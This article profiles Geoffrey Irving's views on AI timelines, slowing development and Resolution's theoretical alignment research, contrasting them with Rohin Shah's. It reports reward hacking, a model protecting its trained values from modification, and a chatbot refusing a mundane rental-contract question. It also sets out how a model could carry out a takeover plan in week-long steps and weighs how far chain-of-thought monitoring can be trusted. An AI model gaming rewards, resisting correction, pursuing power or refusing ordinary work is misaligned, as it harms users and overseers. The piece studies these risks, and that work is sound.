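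Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company instead, which they concede would have solved several problems, including access to models, security and seeing how training is going. They gave two reasons for staying out. The first was "We might need to yell", meaning that they can be louder from outside if their research turns up only obstacles to alignment. The second was the pull towards uniformity, because a company might promise them freedom to try something different, but urgent work on current models would tend to draw them in.

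Irving has since corrected the first reason. He told 80,000 Hours that yelling sounded like something Resolution would do at the end, whereas he wants it to publish obstacles and signs of success throughout its work. He pointed to complexity theory, where some of the most famous results are proofs that whole families of methods can't settle whether P equals NP. A similar result about alignment could give companies a reason to slow down, or show which training methods to avoid.

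The companies' record on theory gives the second reason some support. Irving says they used to be a bit dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but they still aren't doing it. He puts this down to culture and to decades in which experiments kept working. But independent groups are also drawn to urgent work, and Resolution's founders say they worry about this in their own organisation.

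Access is the harder problem, because the founders expect companies to withhold some of their best models for long periods and share them only with groups that have invested heavily in security. In some cases, others besides the company may also decide who gets access. The need for security is part of the founders' argument for one large nonprofit over several small ones, since a large one can spread the cost across many projects. They also admit that hiring experienced researchers may worsen the shortage that holds back other new groups.

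### Slowing down

Irving's 2024 case for government was that safety research needed more time. Two years later, 80,000 Hours asked him when the right moment to slow down AI development would be. He answered "Now", adding that a careful analysis would put it some way in the past. He may have changed his mind, or he may have already thought this but not been free to say so. While at AISI, he told The Cognitive Revolution that he didn't talk about exact timelines, and as a civil servant he declined to put a number on the chance of disaster.

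Irving wants governments to try several measures and see how far they get. Any government can work on defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and possibly AI persuasion without anyone else's agreement. A stronger step is a temporary pause of at least a few months when a company is close to training a really dangerous model, with resources moved from capabilities to safety. Beyond that, he wants governments to seek a treaty under which several countries slow down or pause for longer.

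Irving has a technical reason for wanting even a short pause. The alignment methods that work may turn out to be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten. A company in an all-out race can't easily accept the delay and expense, but it might if its rivals had to wait as well. So a little coordination could determine whether a company uses a sound existing method, even if researchers discover nothing new during the pause.

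He is much vaguer about what to slow down. Asked about research, chip production and the release of models, he said that restricting any of them would probably help but that he had no worked-out answer. This gap matters because each restriction would apply to different people and need different checks. He also doesn't think a slowdown or pause would stop progress, and he expects superintelligence fairly soon even with one.

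Irving was less sure that a slowdown could be achieved, because it depends on political will and on what politicians will consider. But he said the agreement of fewer than ten people would probably be enough: the heads of AI companies, potentially some people in China, and the leaders of a couple of countries. He thought it would be hard for one company to slow down alone, but that doing so might bring the others a lot closer to agreeing. Company heads prefer to wait until everyone moves together, and he called their reasoning "very convenient". If he is right, coordination wouldn't require changing millions of minds, though a lasting agreement would still need many more than ten people to obey it and check that others do.

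That matters most with China. Reed, the interviewer, doubted that anyone could be sure Chinese companies were slowing down as much as American ones. Irving replied that people would have to accept measures that weren't exactly fair to every company. A treaty would need monitoring as well as human audits and inspections. He didn't say how much cheating such a system could miss and still be worthwhile, which a government that suspects its rival of cheating would want to know.

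He was more confident about the economic cost. Even if all training of new models stopped, he expected an "enormous ongoing wave of economic growth" as people learned to use the models they already had, which he thought could go on for ten years. When Reed objected that the gains weren't yet visible in growth statistics, Irving pointed to the heavy use of coding systems and to how he had got better with the tools himself. He admitted that stronger models would do more, and probably more cheaply, but he preferred the extra time.

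This is a better answer to the worry that a pause would waste AI's benefits than to Reed's first question, about how much of the world economy now depends on continued progress. Investors who have paid for future models could lose a lot of money even while people kept finding more uses for the current ones.

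## How soon and how dangerous: his forecasts and who disagrees

Irving wants AI development to slow down now because he thinks superintelligence is close. In the interview of 29 June 2026, Reed suggested that Irving's "modal expectation" was superintelligence within two to three years, and Irving accepted and defended that figure. A mode is the most likely outcome, so the figure doesn't show how much probability he puts on later dates. He agreed that it "could be 10 years", and Reed wrote in a summary of the interview that Irving hopes progress will take ten to twenty years.

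### Why he expects it soon

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. Many people therefore expect AI to improve quickly on these tasks and stall on fuzzy ones that need judgement, such as running an election campaign. Irving thinks they put too much weight on this possibility. He told 80,000 Hours that fuzzy skills do lag, but probably not by years.

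He expects companies to start with tasks they can check and expand to others from there. He believes that since OpenAI's o1, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, companies have also trained models using other models' judgements of their answers. This gives a usable training signal on somewhat fuzzier tasks before it becomes unreliable, though Irving said he wasn't at a company in that period and doesn't know for certain. Customers then try the models on similar tasks, and the company sees where the models fail and buys or generates data to address those failures. This process takes a lot of work and money but doesn't require a sudden leap in how well models generalise.

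Reed accepted this picture but thought it implied ten years, because companies would need so much data on long, vague jobs like running a business. Irving replied that models are getting better at producing the data. There are plenty of records of people doing such work, but most are static accounts of a single attempt. A model good at AI research could turn them into environments where another model can try, fail and try again. He also expects some of the planning skill models learn from programming to carry over to doing taxes or running a company.

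The weak point in Irving's argument is the lack of measurements. He wished someone published curves of progress on tasks without checkable answers, but knew of none. His central premise therefore rests largely on his impression of the models, and he conceded that, as a researcher himself, he might overrate how far research and programming skills extend.

Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, expects a slower process. In an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, he distinguished AI that makes human researchers more productive from AI that adds new researchers who can be copied freely. He thinks only the second kind could produce explosive growth, and that most current progress is still of the first kind. Chip designers, for example, went from drawing circuits by hand to using software without setting off an explosion. Shah also expects the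 first automated researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so a full explosion would come years after research is first automated.

Irving's figure doesn't rule out such a slow process. He gave no median, and someone who thinks 2028 is the most likely single year for superintelligence could still have a median much later, because the remaining probability may be spread over decades.

The June figure also doesn't show that Irving's timelines had shortened, because he had declined to give timelines or a probability of catastrophe in the Cognitive Revolution episode from March 2026, when he was still a civil servant. He said then that he and AISI placed significant weight on fast progress, and that anyone 99% certain about whether big obstacles lay ahead was probably wrong. After leaving government he gave a number of years, but in the June interview he still gave no probability of catastrophe.

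### His record as a forecaster

Irving says that by 2018 he expected the current route to AGI, language models plus reinforcement learning, to be enough, and that he set this out in early 2019 in the document he had promised Amodei. He reasoned that text on the internet contains good and bad ways of thinking, and that training could pick out the good ones and strengthen them. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had encouraged him because it became the strongest player in the world by combining explicit search with learned intuition.

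His interviews are consistent with this memory but don't confirm it. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (March 2019), he called natural language the most important domain for debate because people use it to discuss abstract and moral ideas. That is a reason to align AI through language, but it doesn't imply that language is enough to build AGI. He said that debate might need only ordinary language modelling or might also need a search like AlphaGo Zero's, and that his team was still finding out. When the host mentioned AGI "maybe in the next 30 years", Irving offered no date of his own.

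Irving's slides from the following month list natural language and reasoning among OpenAI's key capabilities, which also fits. In 2022 he told Filan that people would want to use language to align strong models whatever the task, but he did not claim that language would suffice for AGI, and he gave no timeline. The 2019 document would be much better evidence than any of these.

Irving told The Cognitive Revolution that he looks prescient partly because he inherited ideas from Amodei and Christiano at OpenAI, and partly because he borrowed intuitions from theoretical computer science. He said those intuitions let you predict a good deal about what will happen, but not exactly when.

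He also admits a mistake about timing, having expected companies to get reasoning models working "a bit earlier" than 2024. He now suspects that the training methods needed tuning, and that the underlying language models had to become good enough at correcting their own errors to sustain long chains of reasoning. His mistake was small and is only one case, but it is a mild reason to lengthen his current forecast.

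In 2019 Irving was also relatively optimistic that, for a while after AGI arrived, people would use it for slow, deliberate work and wouldn't have it take a million actions in a row. That expectation has not held up well, because companies already deploy agents that carry out long plans, before AGI has arrived. By March 2026 Irving thought the world was not on track to be as careful about deployment as it could be.

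### Does good behaviour survive past human level?

Short timelines would be much less frightening if AI that behaves well now could be trusted to keep behaving well as it gets smarter. Irving says he and Amodei already disagreed about this at OpenAI, where they sketched it on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. In Irving's recollection, Amodei thought that if you train a model on a lot of good behaviour and scale it up, the good behaviour generalises, though Amodei might put it differently.

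Irving expects a phase shift, his term for a change in how AI behaves once models pass the level at which humans can supervise them. All the evidence about today's methods comes from models weaker than people in many ways, so people can still catch their mistakes and correct the training. Past that level, models will increasingly supervise their own training. They may keep steering themselves towards better behaviour if they are good enough by then, but if they fall slightly short, their errors may compound. Some training methods may have no good end state, however carefully a company starts. Irving doesn't claim to know which of these cases holds.

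Reed objected that people had trained superhuman Go programs without any catastrophe. Irving answered that the problem does appear in Go. If a program trains only against an opponent of fixed strength, it learns tricks that beat that opponent but loses badly to a strong player. Irving, a decent amateur, had found that playing too many games against much weaker players taught him bad moves too. In AI training, the weak opponent is the human supervisor, or whatever reward stands in for one, and using tricks to beat it is called reward hacking.

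The example shows that a fixed, weak supervisor spoils training. It doesn't show that a badly supervised AI would become dangerous, because the spoiled Go program is only bad at Go and has no goals outside the game. Companies also intend to strengthen the supervisor as the model improves, which is the point of scalable oversight. Irving worries that they will pick a form of oversight that works for today's models but later fails without their noticing.

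He tells another story about a game to illustrate how fast the change could come. As an undergraduate he wrote a program to play a board game. He kept beating it as he increased the number of moves it looked ahead, but after he added a couple more, it beat him easily every time.

His main evidence that good behaviour in one domain may not carry over to another comes from DeepMind's Sparrow, which was fairly good at avoiding racist statements in its factual answers. After the team trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Reed suggested that a much more capable model would surely generalise from one to the other. Irving replied that Anthropic's Claude Fable had just refused to help with a mundane question about his rental contract in Berkeley, apparently mistaking it for a cyberattack.

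Both anecdotes show imperfect generalisation, but in the Claude one the model was too cautious, which gives little reason to expect a stronger model to turn malicious. Sparrow's failure was also easy to see, and developers could respond with more data or a different method. A failure that nobody could recognise would be much harder to fix.

Reward hacking is better evidence for Irving's side. Companies have tried hard to remove it, but it still turns up in deployed models. He told The Cognitive Revolution that training away the bad behaviour developers find can leave them with a harder problem, because their methods catch only a fraction of it and the failures that survive tend to be the ones all the methods miss. Several layers of defence could then fail together.

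Other experiments have had mixed results. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code without disclosing it, and the model began to admire dictators. OpenAI found that the effects of training on good behaviour can spread too. Irving thinks models learn from human text that certain traits go together, so changing one changes the others. This is his main source of optimism, because a well-understood set of good traits might persist as models become superintelligent. But heavy training can also damage that set of traits. At AISI, David Africa found that training models to be consistent could make their written reasoning harder to read.

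### Shah's case and the length of a plan

Shah takes catastrophic misalignment seriously enough to work on it, but he sees "no particularly compelling argument" that it happens by default. In Wiblin's summary of his case, companies don't yet use reinforcement learning tasks that last longer than a week. This training should teach models to pursue quick rewards, and gives them little reason to develop the far-reaching goals that would lead them to seek power. Shah also thinks most reported cases of AI scheming don't resemble the kind people fear. In one Anthropic experiment, for example, a model tried to protect its trained values from modification, which is arguably what its training had taught it to do.

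Irving called the argument from short tasks "completely wrong". A plan to take over the world might last for years, but a model could spend a week writing it and then carry it out in steps that each take less than a week. The model would need to recover from errors along the way, but it would already have learned to do that from week-long tasks. The length of the whole plan is therefore a poor guide to how hard the plan is to carry out.

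This answers the version Reed put to him, that models won't learn to take over the world because a takeover takes longer than their training tasks. It doesn't fully answer Shah's own version, which is about what models will want, because a model could learn to string together many short tasks without wanting to take over. Irving's separate answer is that planning consists of finding useful intermediate goals, and that gathering resources and power is useful for many ends. He also sees no reason why a model that cheats in small ways would become good once it could cheat on a large scale.

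Shah says nobody has a compelling argument that things go wrong by default, while Irving says nobody has a strong argument that they go right. Both can be correct, but they disagree about how much experience with weaker models should reassure us. Shah thinks researchers can practise now on problems like overseeing superhuman systems, and will anticipate most problems. But he moved some way towards Irving's view when he told Wiblin that a model's tendency to behave badly could change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have big effects.

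They also seem to differ on how far to trust models' written reasoning. Shah's median estimate is that monitoring a model's chain of thought will stay useful for around four to five years. Irving points out that people often guess an answer by intuition and then come up with the reasons, and he expects models to do the same.

### Mistakes you can't repeat

Reed noticed that the Go example might also support the optimists. If weak supervision makes a model bad at its task, capabilities should stall along with alignment, and superintelligence would come later. Irving acknowledged this as one of the arguments against fast progress, but replied that developers notice when a model is weak. While building AlphaGo, the team sometimes trained a version that looked superhuman when it played copies of itself but lost easily to a human, so they changed something and tried again.

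He illustrated the difference with a made-up example in which each new generation of superintelligent AI has a 20% chance of being no good and a 20% chance of taking over the world. A company that builds a bad model loses one generation and can try again, but nobody can try again after a takeover.

The gap becomes very large over several generations. At a 20% failure rate, a company needs 1.25 attempts on average for each useful model, so five generations take about six attempts. If the takeover risks are independent, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 51% after three generations and 33% after five.

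The 20% is an illustration, not Irving's estimate, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If developers caught half of the dangerous models before deployment, the chance of getting through five generations would rise to 59%. If one underlying flaw determined the outcome for every generation, which is closer to what Irving says about correlated failures, surviving the first would be good evidence about the rest. Shah's optimism amounts to expecting developers to catch nearly all the failures in time. The asymmetry holds under any of these assumptions, but its importance depends on the failure rate, which nobody knows.

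### What Resolution is trying

Irving says Resolution's task is to find ways to "buy the future", meaning to learn about superintelligence before anyone builds it. Companies do this by studying the strongest models they have. Resolution plans to add mathematical models of superintelligent systems and small experiments, each designed around an obstacle that should appear later.

Resolution's founders would like guarantees that a training method makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough data and training time. Such results exist for some simple learning algorithms, but not for neural networks. The founders want to prove results under stated assumptions and then move real training as close as possible to those assumptions, rather than prove guarantees for neural networks themselves. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a typical success would be to show in a toy setting that one algorithm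 gets past an obstacle and another doesn't. A company could then try to scale up the one that works.

The founders also expect their lines of research to help one another. For example, learning theory could show when a debate game has an honest winning strategy that ordinary training never reaches. Research on personas and learning theory might also show when to intervene during training, and work on scalable oversight might show what to aim for.

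Theory also suits their plan to automate research, because a computer can check a proof, while an experiment may mislead in many ways. In their words, "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". They pointed to AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, as a sign that such research had become possible. But someone still has to choose which theorems are worth proving, and in June the founders thought AI was well behind the best human researchers at this.

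Irving co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026), which warns about the same strategy. He told 80,000 Hours that AI can improve capabilities step by step because developers can measure each step. It can also automate experiments on reward hacking in current models, but those experiments may not reveal what changes once AI passes human level. Working that out takes conceptual judgement that is hard to check. Even an honest AI could make mistakes that its supervisors miss. Resolution's founders cite the paper and say they aren't confident that automation will work in time.

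Shah is more hopeful here as well. He expects alignment researchers to keep studying current failures, forecasting perhaps a year ahead and fixing problems with ordinary machine learning. This work is very similar to capabilities research, so AI that speeds up capabilities research should also speed up alignment research if companies devote the computing power to it. He worries more that governance won't keep up.

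An experiment published in August supports part of this. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success in mitigating alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The experiment covered only ten failures and didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training. The paper also cautions that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, the kind that worries Irving.

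### Proofs of safety and the time left

Irving is enthusiastic about theory but doubts that it will prove an AI is safe. In a 2024 thread he doubted proof-based safety on quantitative grounds, and in March 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution that he didn't expect "proofs of safety of any kind". He hopes for theories with plausible assumptions, theorems that follow from them, and experiments to test whether the assumptions hold, with many judgement calls along the way.

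Applying singular learning theory, which Timaeus brought to Resolution, takes judgement. Some of its theorems concern an ideal learner that updates its beliefs perfectly on each new piece of data, but nobody trains language models that way. Researchers apply the intuition to these models anyway, using approximations that aren't guaranteed to give the right answer. Proofs can also contain mistakes. Irving said in the same interview that a paper from the previous year on obfuscated arguments, almost certainly the one on prover-estimator debate, had turned out to have a flaw and that a revision was coming.

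The British research agency ARIA has been more ambitious about guarantees. Its *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) describes a programme to show that AI with "quantitative safety guarantees" is a viable path. ARIA wants a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or managing a supply chain, where the AI would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Success there wouldn't refute Irving, because a safe grid is much easier to specify than an honest superintelligence. He thinks formal proofs are well worth funding for software security but will contribute little to alignment.

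Irving once imagined a larger role for proofs. In 2019 he told the Future of Life Institute that people might eventually use a trusted debating AI to obtain a perfect theorem prover, and then ask for a proof that alignment works. He was talking about a time after the most dangerous period, so this doesn't flatly contradict his later view, but he no longer suggests such a proof even as a distant possibility.

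His view on whether alignment is solvable has been steadier. In 2024 he was hopeful that many approaches could work in principle, but thought safety research was moving too slowly. In March 2026 he said he was fairly optimistic that a solution exists, and that humans or machines will have found it in fifty, a hundred or a thousand years. His reason came from complexity theory, where the defender usually wins if they get to design the game. He added that people might not find the solution in time.

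By June he was more specific about what could make alignment impossible in practice. If it requires developers to hit a very precise target, he said, "we're not going to make it". The hope is that the target is wide and that training can correct small errors. He thought so few people had tried that there might still be easy discoveries to make, perhaps within six months or a year if the mathematics proves shallow. But he warned Reed that "Hope is not like a lot of probability", and said he would be more optimistic if AI weren't advancing faster and faster.
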